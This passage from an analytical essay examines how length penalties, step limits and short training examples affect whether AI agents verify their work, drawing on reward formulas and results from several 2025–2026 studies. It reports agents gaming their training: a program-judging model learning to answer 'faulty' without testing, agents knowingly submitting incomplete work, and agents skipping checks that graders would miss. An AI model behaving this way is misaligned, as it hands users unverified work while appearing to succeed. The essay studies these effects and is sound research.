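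A recent example is Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, who trained a small coding agent at Microsoft Research. FrogNano has 4 billion weights and learned from about 1,500 synthetic software tasks in five rounds. From the third round on, a correct attempt that ended within its limits earned:

- reward = 1, if *n* ≤ *N*
- reward = 1 − α ln(*n*/*N*), if *n* > *N*

Here *n* is the number of tokens the model wrote, *N* is the number it can write before the penalty starts, and α sets how harsh the penalty is. The count includes reasoning, text and tool calls, but not tool results. Failed attempts score zero however short they are, so the model gains nothing by giving up quickly.

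Suppose the allowance is 10,000 tokens and α is 0.1, both invented values:

| Tokens written in a correct attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.00 |
| 20,000 | 0.93 |
| 40,000 | 0.86 |
| 80,000 | 0.79 |

Each doubling in length lowers the reward by the same 0.07, so one more check lowers it less in a long attempt than in a short one. After 20,000 tokens, a 500-token check lowers the reward by about 0.0025. If the agent has an 80% chance of success, raising that chance to about 80.2% is enough to make up for the loss in expected reward. A command that runs the tests may take only 30 tokens, and the formula doesn't count the thousands of tokens of test results that come back.

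By itself, this penalty barely discourages useful checks, but comparing attempts with each other can make it much stronger. Kim and colleagues ran eight attempts at each task and scored each attempt by subtracting the average reward from its own reward, then dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts pass, with a reward of 1.00 for the four short ones and 0.93 for the four longer ones. The average is 0.965 and the standard deviation is 0.035, so the short attempts score +1 and the longer ones −1. The scores would be the same if the gap in reward were a tenth of the size. Training would then push the model away from correct work because it was slightly longer.

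If instead four of the eight attempts fail, two pass with 1.00 and two pass with 0.93, their scores are about −1.00, +1.07 and +0.93 respectively. Training then strengthens the long correct attempts almost as much as the short ones. Kim and colleagues trained FrogNano only on mixed groups like this, discarding groups in which every attempt passed or every attempt failed. Using the same formula but keeping the all-pass groups would put much more pressure on the model to be brief.

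Every token in an attempt also gets the same score. If an agent runs a good test and then fails for some other reason, training makes the test less likely. Training also reinforces pointless checks when the attempt succeeds. These errors should partly average out over many attempts, but training never scores an individual check separately for whether it was worthwhile.

### What happened to FrogNano

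Kim and colleagues tested each version of the agent on the same 500 software problems. Between the second and third rounds, when the penalty took effect, average output fell from 16,300 tokens to 13,200, while the number of steps rose from 30 to 34. The agent was therefore writing less per step, about 390 tokens instead of 540. The share of problems solved rose from 53.4% to 58.3%. By the fifth round, the agent was writing 19,300 tokens over 63 steps, despite the penalty.

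The training records look less reassuring, because tool calls fell from 52 to 39 per attempt during the third round. Shell commands fell from roughly 43 to 26, while the agent read and edited files slightly more. An agent uses the shell both to explore and to run tests, so these totals don't show which it cut. Part of the drop may also be a counting artifact, because the agent often made several calls in one step in the second round and seldom did so later.

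Over the whole of training, the share of attempts containing at least one verification action rose from 53.4% in the original model to 94.3% in the final one. Two of the five rounds had no length penalty, and Kim and colleagues didn't report how often the agent would have checked without it. Their result shows that an agent can learn to check under this kind of penalty, but the penalty may still have affected how often it checked.

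Among attempts at the same task, those that passed were 8 percentage points more likely to include a test after the last edit than those that failed. Only correct attempts received any reward, so training may have strengthened the habit of checking, which could explain why it survived.

Stopping too soon accounted for 7% of the final agent's failures, and reasoning errors for 91%. Failures after step 80 were rare but fit the brevity hypothesis better. In almost all of them, the agent acknowledged that its work was incomplete and submitted it anyway.

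### Other ways to charge for length

A length penalty on each turn works quite differently from one on the whole attempt. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) trained agents on customer service and travel planning. According to the appendix, turns of up to 2,000 tokens received no penalty, a turn of 5,000 tokens received a penalty of about 0.1, and the final penalty was the average over all turns, again only for successful attempts. If an agent takes one turn of 5,000 tokens and nine of under 2,000, its penalty is about 0.01. Adding a short turn to check its work lowers the penalty to about 0.009. This rule discourages long deliberation before an action but very slightly rewards extra short checks. The main text instead describes a penalty on attempts of more than 15,000 tokens, which would penalize a check once the attempt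 was that long.

A hard limit can be much harsher. In FrogNano's first four rounds, an attempt could have at most 75 turns. An agent that had solved the task but was still working when it reached a limit got a reward of 0.5. With the invented values above, the logarithmic penalty would cut the reward that far only for an attempt 148 times as long as the free allowance. An agent that finishes its edits on turn 70 and then runs a long series of tests therefore risks the lower reward. Test results also fill the context window, so they can push an agent towards a limit even when the length penalty ignores them. Penaloza and colleagues discarded attempts above a limit, which was 25,000 tokens in most of their runs, so the model learned nothing from those attempts, even the successful ones.

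Developers can also penalize each correct attempt for being longer than the other correct attempts. The penalty for including a check then depends on what those other attempts did. If seven correct attempts skip the check and happen to be right, the eighth, which includes it, gets the lowest reward.

| Rule | What it charges for | Effect on one extra short check |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic penalty on the attempt (Kim and colleagues) | Tokens above a free allowance | Small cost, shrinking as the attempt gets longer |
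| Average penalty per turn (Penaloza and colleagues) | Long individual turns | No cost, or a tiny gain |
| Half reward at a limit (Kim and colleagues) | Running out of turns, tokens or time | No cost until the limit, then a large one |
| Discarding long attempts (Penaloza and colleagues) | Nothing directly | Training ignores the attempt if the check takes it over the limit |
| Penalty relative to other correct attempts | Being longer than the others | Costly if the others skipped the check |

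Training examples can favour brevity even without a length penalty. Penaloza and colleagues trained their model with hints taken from a stronger model's successful attempts, using the one with the fewest steps for each task. This removes wandering and repetition, but it also favours an attempt that skipped a check and succeeded by luck over one that did the check. Developers can also switch a length penalty on and off during training, or train only on short episodes.

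### Which pressures reach an agent's checks?

Chat preferences can only reward or penalize what people notice. A rater sees the message, and a user waiting for it notices the thinking time, but neither is likely to know whether an agent ran a second search at step 40. By contrast, a penalty on every token the model writes affects messages, reasoning and tool calls, including calls used for checks.

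Both agent projects used the penalty to limit the computation that training needed. Kim and colleagues added theirs because attempts kept getting longer, so each further round of training took more computation, and because models that wrote very long attempts were harder to improve. Penaloza and colleagues ran their experiments on two graphics processors with a limit of 25,000 tokens, which their agents' attempts often exceeded at first. Limiting computation in task training therefore seems a more likely source of skipped checks than chat preferences. But these agents had between 4 and 8 billion weights, and the largest companies may train theirs differently.

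There is little published evidence about those companies. Most of the methods in Zhu and Li's survey come from research on mathematics problems, and only one of the nearly 40 training methods it lists was tested on repairs to real software projects. OpenAI does not disclose in its behaviour guidelines, prompting guide or release notes whether its training reward includes a penalty for length, cost or time. It came closest in June 2025, when it released a version of o4-mini that was supposed to improve the length of its responses, then withdrew it within a week because automated monitoring had flagged more of its content. The company evidently adjusts length in the model itself as well as through settings, but it didn't say how, or whether it wanted longer or shorter responses. Anthropic states that its models learned their effort levels in training, without specifying what the reward penalised.

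Whatever the formula, rewarding brevity only in successful attempts preserves the incentive to check for an error only if the grader would detect that error. Kim and colleagues estimated that 28% of the requirements in their task descriptions matched at least one grading test in the first round, and 38% in the fifth. An agent that checked the other requirements was using tokens on work that probably didn't affect its grade. Once the penalty was in place, an equally successful attempt that skipped those checks could get a slightly higher reward.

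## When is a check worth its cost?

A reward that discourages checking does harm only if it discourages checks worth making. Below is a simplified model for deciding which checks those are. Its numbers are illustrative except where they come from a named study.

Suppose an agent has just finished a step. There is a chance *p* that the step contains an error, and a chance *q* that a check would find that error. Finding it now instead of later avoids a loss *L*. On average the check saves *p* × *q* × *L*, and it costs *c* whether or not it finds anything. It is therefore worth making when

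*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

*L* is how much worse it is to fix the error later than now, which can be much less than the total damage the error causes. If waiting makes the error no harder to fix, there is no reason to check for it now.

Here are two cases, with everything measured in tokens:

| | Chat | Agent run |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error (*p*) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance that the check finds it (*q*) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
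| Loss avoided (*L*) | 500 | 190,000 |
| Average saving (*p* × *q* × *L*) | 20 | 7,600 |
| Cost of the check (*c*) | 300 | 300 |
| Better choice | Skip | Check |

In the chat, the person notices the mistake and asks again, which uses 500 tokens. In the agent run, the agent makes the mistake at step 10 of 200, but it is discovered only at the end, so the agent has to redo 190 steps of 1,000 tokens each. With these numbers, the check breaks even when an error would waste 7,500 tokens, or about eight later steps.

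A count of tokens leaves out the person's time, but including it doesn't change the chat result. If the model writes 100 tokens a second, the check makes every user wait 3 seconds. Asking again takes half a minute, so the check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 30 = 1.2 seconds. The result would change if the person didn't notice a mistake, such as a wrong filing deadline, because *L* could then be a large fine.

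The agent case rests on the extreme assumption that all the later work is wasted. If only a tenth of that work depended on the mistake, the saving would fall to 760 tokens, which is still more than the check uses.

There are few real measurements of *L*. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to it for failed runs by teams of agents. Claude read each run and marked where the fatal error entered and where it became visible. In 88 of the runs, the median gap was 5.5 steps, the mean was 17.9 and the longest was 126. If each step takes 1,000 tokens and all the steps need redoing, a 300-token check would save an average of 220 tokens at the median gap, less than it uses, but 716 at the mean gap. The mean is the better guide for a general habit, because a few very long gaps account for much of the loss. But it is probably too high for errors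 in general, since errors that agents quickly noticed and fixed are less likely to appear in a sample of failures.

### A check has to change what happens next

The condition is a simple case of the *value of information* in decision theory: finding something out is worthwhile only if it could change a decision. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) credit this idea to a 1966 paper by Howard. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, they apply it to agents that rely on facts stored in earlier sessions. In their example, an agent has a customer's address from sixty days ago. It should probably use the address to send routine printed documents, but confirm it before shipping something valuable. The address is equally reliable in both cases, so reliability alone can't determine whether to check it.

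Their model also lets the agent decline to act, which the simple condition leaves out, so higher stakes don't always justify more checking. Suppose the address has a 10% chance of being wrong, a check costs 1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time, and declining costs 10. The agent should ship without checking if a wrong delivery would cost less than about 31, and check first if it would cost between 31 and 720. Above 720 it should decline without checking, because even if a check confirmed the address, the remaining risk would be too high to make the check worthwhile.

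Agents can also find an error and carry on without fixing it. In 68 of the 95 failed runs in the study of agent teams, evidence of the error appeared before the run failed, but in 60 of those 68 no agent acted on it. If an agent acted on its checks' findings at that rate, only 12% of the time, *q* would fall from 0.8 to about 0.1, and the saving in the 200-step run would fall from 7,600 tokens to about 900. The check would still save tokens in that run, but not if the error spoiled only 50 later steps. The true rate is probably higher than 12%, because the sample excludes runs that an agent rescued by acting on the evidence.

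False alarms are another complication. If a check has a chance *f* of leading the agent to spoil correct work, with damage *M*, the condition becomes

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *M*

Suppose *f* is 5% in the 200-step run and spoiling correct work does as much damage as missing an error. False alarms then waste 9,025 tokens on average, more than the 7,600 that the check saves. A test suite that reliably passes correct code avoids this problem because its *f* is close to zero.

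Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, derive nearly the same condition for agents that pass work along a chain. They multiply the saving by the chance that the next agent doesn't introduce a new error, because catching one error achieves little if the next agent ruins the work. Weak agents may therefore gain less from a check than their high error rates suggest. Their result is for a stylised model, which they tested mostly in simulations.

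### How errors accumulate

So far we have assumed that only one step can go wrong. If each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of error, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If checks catch and fix 80% of errors, the error rate falls to 0.2% per step and the chance of success rises to 0.998^100, or about 82%.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula to work out how long a task a model can complete. With 99% accuracy per step, the chance of success falls below half at 69 steps. With 99.8% accuracy, it falls below half at about 350 steps, so catching four out of five errors lets the model handle tasks about five times as long.

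This calculation gives each error only one chance of detection, as when an agent looks over its latest edit and moves on. If the agent instead runs a full test suite after every step, each run can catch errors that earlier runs missed, as in Anand and Singh's model. With the same 1% error rate and 80% detection rate, the chance that the work contains an error then levels off at about 1.2% as the chain gets longer, whereas without checks it climbs towards 100%.

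Checking after every step isn't necessarily best, though. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, analyse an agent that checks at intervals and, if the check fails, redoes everything since the last successful check. When checks are reliable and errors are rare, the best interval is roughly

steps between checks ≈ √(cost of a check, in steps ÷ error rate per step)

For a 300-token check, 1,000-token steps and a 1% error rate, the best interval between checks is √(0.3 ÷ 0.01), or about five steps. An agent that skips four out of five possible checks may therefore be checking as often as it should.

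They tested this approach on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, with chains of 16 calculations on very large numbers. The model got 4.9% of steps wrong, and a check used 87% as many tokens as a step. Their rule called for a check every four steps. With those checks, only 1 of 100 new chains failed, compared with 49 of 100 in a separate set without checks. Each checked chain used about as many tokens as 25 steps. That figure doesn't include the harness's work in finding a shortcut formula for each four-step segment, which made the checks easier.

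### When the independence assumption fails

The 37% and 82% figures assume that every step has the same chance of error and that errors at different steps are independent. This can be roughly true. For the 16-step chains, the simple formula predicted 45% success without checks, and the measured rate was 51%. But even in those chains, error rates varied sharply from one point to another.

The same step can be harder when it is part of a longer task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on chains of 24 calculations and on chains of 48 that began with the same 24. The model got the first 24 right in 697 of 800 runs on the short chains, but in 573 of 800 on the long ones. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt seem to account for most of the difference. An error rate measured on short tasks may therefore be too low for long ones.

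Errors can also cause more errors. Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in models' records of their earlier answers, and the more they planted, the more mistakes the models made later. Models that reasoned before answering were largely unaffected. For the others, catching an error early would save more than the formula implies, because it would also prevent some later errors.

Several errors may have the same cause. In the date-format example, all 13 missed files came from one narrow search. When errors cluster like this, more runs have no errors than the formula predicts, but the runs that do have errors have many. Checks can also fail for the same reason as the original work. Repeating that narrow search would miss the same files, but a formula that treated the repeats as independent checks would predict almost certain success.

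It is also unclear whether the error rate changes as a task goes on. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested assuming a constant failure rate as a good starting point. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work would then have a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord had changed his mind by February 2026, when he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that a new analysis by Gus Hamilton fitted a falling rate for every model.

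Ruiqi Zhao shows that such data can't establish this. If some tasks are hard and others easy, each with its own constant failure rate, agents fail the hard ones early. The runs that last longest are then mostly on easy tasks, so the average failure rate appears to fall even though no single task's rate has changed. Either way, there is a good case for checking the first steps of a long task, because early errors can spoil more of the later work.

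### What a length penalty changes

A length penalty changes which checks are worth making during training. The expected reward of an attempt is its chance of success multiplied by the reward for success. A check raises the chance of success but adds length, which lowers the reward. Training favours the check only if the proportional increase in the chance of success more than offsets the proportional decrease in the reward.

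Take a training task with a single 1,000-token step and a 1% chance of error. A successful attempt starts with a reward of 1 and loses 0.05 for every 1,000 tokens. A 300-token check again catches four errors in five:

| | Chance of success | Reward for success | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 99.0% | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Check | 99.8% | 0.935 | 0.933 |

The check would have to raise the chance of success by 1.6 percentage points to break even, but even a perfect check could raise it by only 1 point. The best policy for a model on these tasks is therefore never to check.

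Suppose the same model gets a task with 100 such steps and no length penalty. Without checks, it uses 100,000 tokens and succeeds 37% of the time. With a check after every step, it uses 130,000 tokens and succeeds 82% of the time. If someone restarts the task after every failure, the habit of skipping checks to save tokens raises the average use per success from 159,000 tokens to 273,000.

On the one-step task, skipping the check uses fewer tokens per success, 1,010 compared with 1,303. With these numbers, checking every step uses fewer tokens per success once the task has at least 33 steps. A model trained only on shorter tasks could learn never to check and still do well throughout training.

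The length penalty alone doesn't cause this problem. If the training tasks also had 100 steps and checks lowered the reward for success by the same 1.6%, training would strongly favour checks because they would more than double the chance of success. Real penalties can also be milder, as the logarithmic one used for FrogNano seems to have been. Kim and colleagues report that the penalty limited the growth of the agent's output without noticeably hurting its performance. The danger is greatest when the penalty is steep, the training tasks are short and easy, and the model carries the habit into longer work.

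### Four predictions

The model leads to four predictions, which researchers could test separately:

1. Agents skip more useful checks when checking was more expensive in training. A higher price means that a check must raise success by more before training favours it. To test this, researchers could train copies of a model on the same tasks with different length penalties, then remove the penalty and count skipped checks that would have found an error. The prediction is wrong if the steeper penalties shorten the output but the copies skip equally many useful checks. Success rates alone wouldn't settle it, because an agent can skip a useful check and still be lucky.

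2. Checking habits follow surface cues of the training setting. A model can't read *L* from its input, but it can read a chat-like format, a request for a quick answer or a familiar kind of short task. An agent should therefore check less when a long job looks like one of the short tasks from its training, even if the consequences of an error are the same. The prediction is wrong if checking rises and falls with the consequences and ignores the wording and format. Researchers would have to state the consequences explicitly, because "just a quick fix" can be a sensible hint that the user cares little about errors.

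3. Agents stop in response to such cues more than to the value of further work. When to stop is a question in the theory of *optimal stopping*, which deals with when to quit a process that might still improve. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Scaling*, use a model with the same logic as the checking condition: another step is worthwhile if the chance of an improvement, multiplied by its likely size, exceeds the price of the step. The prediction is wrong if agents with more left to gain keep working longer, while cues such as having just handed in some work make little difference.

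4. Brevity does little harm where feedback is free and immediate. Suppose the harness runs the tests after every edit and shows the agent the result. An error then spoils about one step before it comes to light, so an extra 300-token check saves only 40 tokens on average, and skipping it is right even in a 200-step run. The prediction is wrong if brief agents do just as badly, compared with thorough ones, whether or not they get this feedback. Researchers would also need to record whether the agents acted on the feedback, since an agent that ignores failed tests gains nothing from seeing them.

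There is evidence that some models check too much, which is compatible with these predictions. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models scenarios in which they could pay to test the work of unreliable partners. The prompts listed the prices and the chances of failure, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice exactly. In 32 of the scenarios no test was worth its price, but six of the seven models regularly bought one anyway. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 29 of the 32. Of the 108 unnecessary tests, 61 would have been useless even if free. In one scenario, six models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected loss by 0.046. Some models also skipped tests that were worth buying, while GPT-5.6 Sol chose almost perfectly throughout.

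These results don't fit well with a general reluctance to check. They fit the second prediction better, because each scenario named the test and offered it as an option, which may itself have prompted the models to check. An agent at step 40 of a coding job often isn't offered a test. But the models may just be bad at judging what a check is worth, which would lead them to check too much in some cases and too little in others, even without a learned preference for brevity.

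## Does training for short outputs or short episodes make agents check less?

Training for short outputs or short episodes can make agents check less. Some agents trained under strict length penalties or short step limits took fewer actions and did worse work. Milder pressure often did no measurable harm, though, and most of the experiments measured success without counting checks.

### A length penalty on an agent that checks programs

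The clearest case is an agent whose whole job is checking. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ARBITER, a model with 35 billion weights, to judge individual solutions to programming contest problems. ARBITER can write and run its own tests before giving a verdict, but it can't see the contest's hidden tests or a correct solution. If it judges a program faulty, it normally has to describe the bug and supply an input that makes the program fail. When a program is faulty, the right verdict alone earns a reward of 0.05 out of 1, and an input that makes the program fail adds 0.75.

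Attempts grew longer as training went on. In a run without length control, the median rose from 22,600 tokens to 29,500 over 50 training steps. The share of attempts that the system aborted, nearly always for taking too long, rose from 13.6% to 26.6%. Zheye Deng and colleagues therefore added an adaptive penalty, which takes 0.6 off an attempt's reward only if all of these are true:

- The attempt earned at least 0.9.
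- At least a quarter of the attempts at that program share the top reward.
- The attempt is longer than about three quarters of those top attempts.

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at one program, and four of them find a failing input, using 10,000, 12,000, 14,000 and 30,000 tokens. Only the longest of the four loses 0.6. The failed attempts lose nothing, and a lone successful attempt would have kept its full reward at any length. The agent can therefore search for a long time without losing reward when a bug is hard to find. But the length at which the penalty starts depends on the other attempts, so it falls as they get shorter. Once most successful attempts take 8,000 tokens, one that takes 14,000 is likely to lose the 0.6.

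In one comparison run, the penalty stayed on throughout training. The median length first fell from 25,900 tokens to 17,200, and success at finding a failing input peaked at 62.3%. The length then fell to 12,900 tokens, the median number of turns fell from 10 to 7, and success fell to 59.1%. In this second stage, turns fell by 30% and tokens by 25%, so the agent seems to have dropped whole turns instead of writing less in each. FrogNano did the opposite when its penalty took effect. ARBITER needs turns to run tests, so it probably ran fewer tests, although the published figures don't separate tests from other actions.

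The loss of 3.2 percentage points comes from a single run, so some of it could be chance. Average reward also declined late in a run without length control, so a late decline can happen without the penalty. Timeouts may explain the decline in that run, but they can't explain much of the decline under the continuous penalty, where the system aborted only 1.1% of attempts by the end. The first stage also doesn't prove that the lost tokens were useless, because the agent was still learning and its success might have risen further without the penalty.

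For the final version of ARBITER, Zheye Deng and colleagues switched the penalty on and off in phases. This version found a failing input for 62.7% of faulty programs across the test sets, compared with 40.6% for the same model with the same tools before training. Evidently, the model could learn to check much better even under some pressure to be short.

### Agents can stop testing without a length penalty

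ARBITER's testing fell far more in a run that rewarded only the correct verdict and gave no reward for a failing input. Average tool calls fell from 4.9 per attempt to below one, and the share of attempts that used no tools rose from 45% to above 70%. The reward rose during training, but accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%.

This happened because faulty programs made up 85% of the training set, so an agent that always answered "faulty" would be right 85% of the time without running anything. The starting model judged only 71% of programs correctly on a separate benchmark, even with tools, so always answering "faulty" may well have scored higher than testing. The agent learned that testing made little difference to its grade. The run had no length penalty, but someone who saw only the finished agent could easily conclude that one had taught it to save effort.

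Giving up tools doesn't always hurt performance. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) describes an agent that answers questions about images and can use tools to inspect them. It used tools about 20% of the time early in training and later stopped using them. Its final score was still 1.1 percentage points higher than the 58.1% scored by an otherwise identical agent that had never had tools. Using tools early on may have helped the model learn to do without them.

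Penalties can also teach an agent to do nothing. In *RLVP* (2026), agents trained on penalties alone, with no reward for success, finished every run with a success rate of zero. *RLVP* also warns against penalising "unproductive" steps, because the easiest way to avoid them is to take no steps at all. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) similarly argues that a strong penalty early in training may teach a model to avoid tools before it has learned when they help.

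### Penalties on tool calls and turns

Commercial developers also use penalties of this kind. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent from the company Cursor, whose training included this length penalty:

penalty = ((1 + *kx*)^(1−*q*) − 1) ÷ (*k*(1 − *q*))

*k* and *q* set the shape of the curve, and *x* is a weighted total of the tokens in the agent's thinking, tool calls, tool outputs and final message, plus the numbers of tool calls and turns. FrogNano's penalty did not count test results. Composer 2's penalty does, so it rises when a test suite prints thousands of lines, and it also counts the tool call and the turn used to run the tests.

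The curve flattens as *x* grows. With the invented values *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, raising *x* from 3 to 4 adds 0.47 to the penalty, while raising it from 99 to 100 adds only 0.10. An extra check adds nearly five times as much penalty in a very short episode as in a long one. Cursor wanted the agent to be quick on easy requests and to take longer on hard ones, and this penalty encourages that if the agent can tell them apart.

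Cursor found that the agent learned to make several tool calls in parallel, which saves turns without necessarily saving work. Cursor also penalised the agent for writing a to-do list and leaving items unfinished, which discourages stopping early. On Cursor's own benchmark, where the median task changes 181 lines of code, Composer 2 scored 61.3%, compared with 44.2% for its predecessor, so the length penalty didn't prevent strong results on fairly large tasks. But Cursor doesn't report how often the agent ran tests, or how a copy trained without the length penalty would have behaved.

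The coding agents in *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026) were penalized for any turn longer than 2,048 tokens, except the last. A short test run would not trigger this penalty. The agents also lost reward for certain command and execution errors. If a failing test counted as an error, they would lose reward for running a test that found a problem.

A plain penalty on the number of rounds discourages all steps equally, as *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* (2026) points out. Two successful episodes of 20 rounds get the same penalty even if one ends with a useful test and the other ends by repeating an earlier search.

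### Compressed reasoning loses some of its checks

A model can also learn brevity by imitating short examples, with no length penalty. *ConPress* (Deng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that reasoning models reason less about each question when a prompt contains several. Adding "1+1=?" after a mathematics problem cut the reasoning on that problem by 43% in one model and 49% in another. Asking for concise reasoning cut it by only about 24%.

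Jie Deng and colleagues turned this into a training method. They gave each model three questions at a time, threw away the reasoning that led to wrong answers, and kept the shortest correct reasoning for each question. They then trained the model to produce that reasoning when given each question alone, which took about 8,000 examples.

The models wrote much less and lost little accuracy. Averaged over five mathematics tests, Qwen3-4B-Thinking used 49% fewer tokens and lost 0.6 percentage points. A model with 7 billion weights used 34% fewer tokens with no average loss, and one with 1.5 billion used 40% fewer and lost 0.2 points. Qwen3-4B-Thinking lost somewhat more on AIME25, a hard competition test, where it fell from 72.5% to 70.1%. On science questions, which weren't part of the training, two of the models used about a third fewer tokens and lost 0.4 and 1.1 points.

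To see what had disappeared, Jie Deng and colleagues sorted the reasoning by typical words, such as "first" for planning, "what if" for exploration and "check" for verification. All three types appeared fewer times because the text was shorter. Per 100 words, exploration and verification fell substantially while planning stayed about the same. This measures checking only roughly, because a model can write "check" without checking anything, or check a result without using the word.

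They also measured how many tokens the 7-billion-weight model wrote before it first reached the correct answer. Subtracting that from the total gives the reasoning that came afterwards:

| Mathematics test | Tokens before the first correct answer | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 496 → 266 | 374 → 178 |
| MATH500 | 1,681 → 1,038 | 1,320 → 365 |
| AMC | 2,812 → 2,074 | 1,323 → 455 |
| AIME25 | 7,791 → 5,480 | 771 → 609 |

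On MATH500, the model cut 72% of the tokens after the answer and 38% of those before it. Much of the text cut after the answer confirmed answers that were already right, which helps explain why accuracy held up. On AIME25, the model cut more before the answer (30%) than after it (21%). It had little confirmation to remove on these problems, so most of the saving came from the search for a solution.

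This kind of checking brings in no new evidence, so doing less of it may not matter much. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) found that accuracy on AIME problems fell as models reflected more. This doesn't prove that reflection causes errors, since models also reflect more on harder problems.

Stronger pressure to be brief seems to reduce accuracy slightly. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model under several token budgets. The tightest budget gave 86.6% on MATH-500 and 61.1% on a set of Olympiad problems, while a budget of 6,144 tokens gave 88.8% and 63.4%. A similar design could test whether tighter budgets make models skip more checks, but these results cover only accuracy and length.

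### Short episodes teach agents to stop early

A step limit puts a different kind of pressure on an agent, because it doesn't penalize steps within the limit. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) studied this with agents that use websites. At each step, the agent sees the page and can click, type, scroll, go back, search the web, or stop and give its answer. They used Gemma 3 12B, an open model, on tasks from WebArena, a set of working test websites that includes a shop, a forum and a map service. Most tasks take around six steps.

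Before doing any training of their own, they tried a prompt that told the agent to pause and think again whenever it signalled that it had finished. The agent changed its action about 25% of the time, and success rose from 23% to at least 28%. In one case, the agent had found the right address on a page and stopped, although the task was to change the address. After the prompt, it noticed the mistake and clicked the right button.

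The test used only 62 tasks, so the gain is about three more successes. The prompt also lowered success in some areas, such as map tasks. When Shen and colleagues prompted the agent repeatedly, it sometimes got confused and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Even so, the prompt did better than making the agent think longer before each action, which changed its action only 15% of the time and left success at about 26%. Unlike longer thinking, another action can give the agent new information about the website.

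Shen and colleagues then trained agents with limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps, keeping only the successful episodes for the agents to imitate. The agent with the five-step limit learned quickly, but its performance fell with further training. In testing it often stopped too early, even though it could take up to 30 steps. This is to be expected, since every example it had imitated ended within five steps. Short limits also produced fewer and shorter successful episodes, so a lack of training data may partly explain the fall in performance.

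Long limits also caused problems. The agent with a 20-step limit learned slowly and at first treated actions such as trying random links as leading to success. It eventually did better on complex websites but differed little on simple ones. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) reports a more severe case, in which agents that began training with many turns fell into redundant reasoning and unproductive actions until training collapsed.

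Shen and colleagues' solution was a curriculum that starts with short episodes and lengthens them. Adding one step to the limit in each round of training gave 29.5% success after ten rounds, while moving from 10 steps to 20 and then 30 gave 32.3%. The slower schedule had reached a limit of only about 20 steps by then, so the faster one also gave the agent more experience of long episodes. The faster schedule also won in larger tests, which included WebVoyager, a set of tasks on real websites:

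| Training | Success on WebVoyager | Success on WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Limit of 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Limit of 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Limit rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

The agent with a limit of 10 kept shortening its episodes as training continued. Under the rising limit, episodes first became shorter and then longer, and the agent went back and searched the web more often. Its reasoning at each step became shorter over the same period, but this didn't stop it from taking more steps.

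However, more steps didn't reliably lead to more checking. In one task, the agent had to find a software project created in 2022. It found one from 2021, wrote that the project didn't meet the criteria, and submitted it anyway. In FrogNano's late failures, the agent similarly acknowledged that its work was unfinished but still submitted it. The agent had already found the problem in both cases, so another check would have added no new information.

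The best limit also depends on the task. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained agents with limits from 10 to 80 steps. On AppWorld, where an agent works across simulated apps such as Gmail and Spotify, a 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from about 17% with a limit of 10 to about 60% with a limit of 30, and longer limits brought no further gain. On BFCL, a test of calling software functions, the scores levelled off at about 20 steps. Raising the limit from 15 to 50 lowered the same model's average success on BFCL from 66.9% to 60.4%, and training became unstable.

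These results don't isolate the effect of a habit of stopping early, because an episode that reached the limit counted as a failure and an agent with a low limit may have had too few chances to succeed. They show that lengthening episodes doesn't always help. When Zhang and colleagues tried Shen and colleagues' schedule on two model sizes and both tests, it beat both fixed limits, 15 and 50 steps, in two of the four comparisons and lost to both in one. Their own method did better in all four. It sets the limit from the length of the agent's recent successes, plus 10 steps, so the limit can fall as well as rise.

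### Do habits from chat carry over to agent work?

No experiment here tests whether pressure to be brief in chat training makes models skip useful checks on long agent tasks. A direct test would vary that pressure in chat training alone and count the skipped checks. ARBITER's developers trained it under its penalty and tested it on the same kind of task. In ConPress, short reasoning carried over from prompts with several questions to single questions, and from mathematics to science, but the models never used tools.

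The web agent with the five-step limit is the closest evidence for the mismatch hypothesis, which assumes that habits persist when conditions change. The agent kept stopping early after the limit was removed. But it was still doing the same kind of task on the same websites. Chat and agent work differ much more, so a habit learned in chat could be less likely to carry over to agent work.

Before any web training, Gemma, a general-purpose model, stopped too soon often enough for a simple prompt to help. The tendency might have come from chat training, but a model of its size may also just be bad at judging whether a web task is finished.

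Agents may learn to check less during agent training rather than from chat. Composer 2 and FrogNano were both trained on coding tasks with length penalties, so if they skip useful checks, that training could be the reason. Agent training can also have the opposite effect. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), reinforcement learning raised an agent's average number of tool calls per attempt from 31.3 to 40.9, and the agent corrected itself more often. Its attempts became shorter, or used fewer tools, in only 8 of 30 before-and-after comparisons. Training like this could remove much of a model's earlier habit of doing little.

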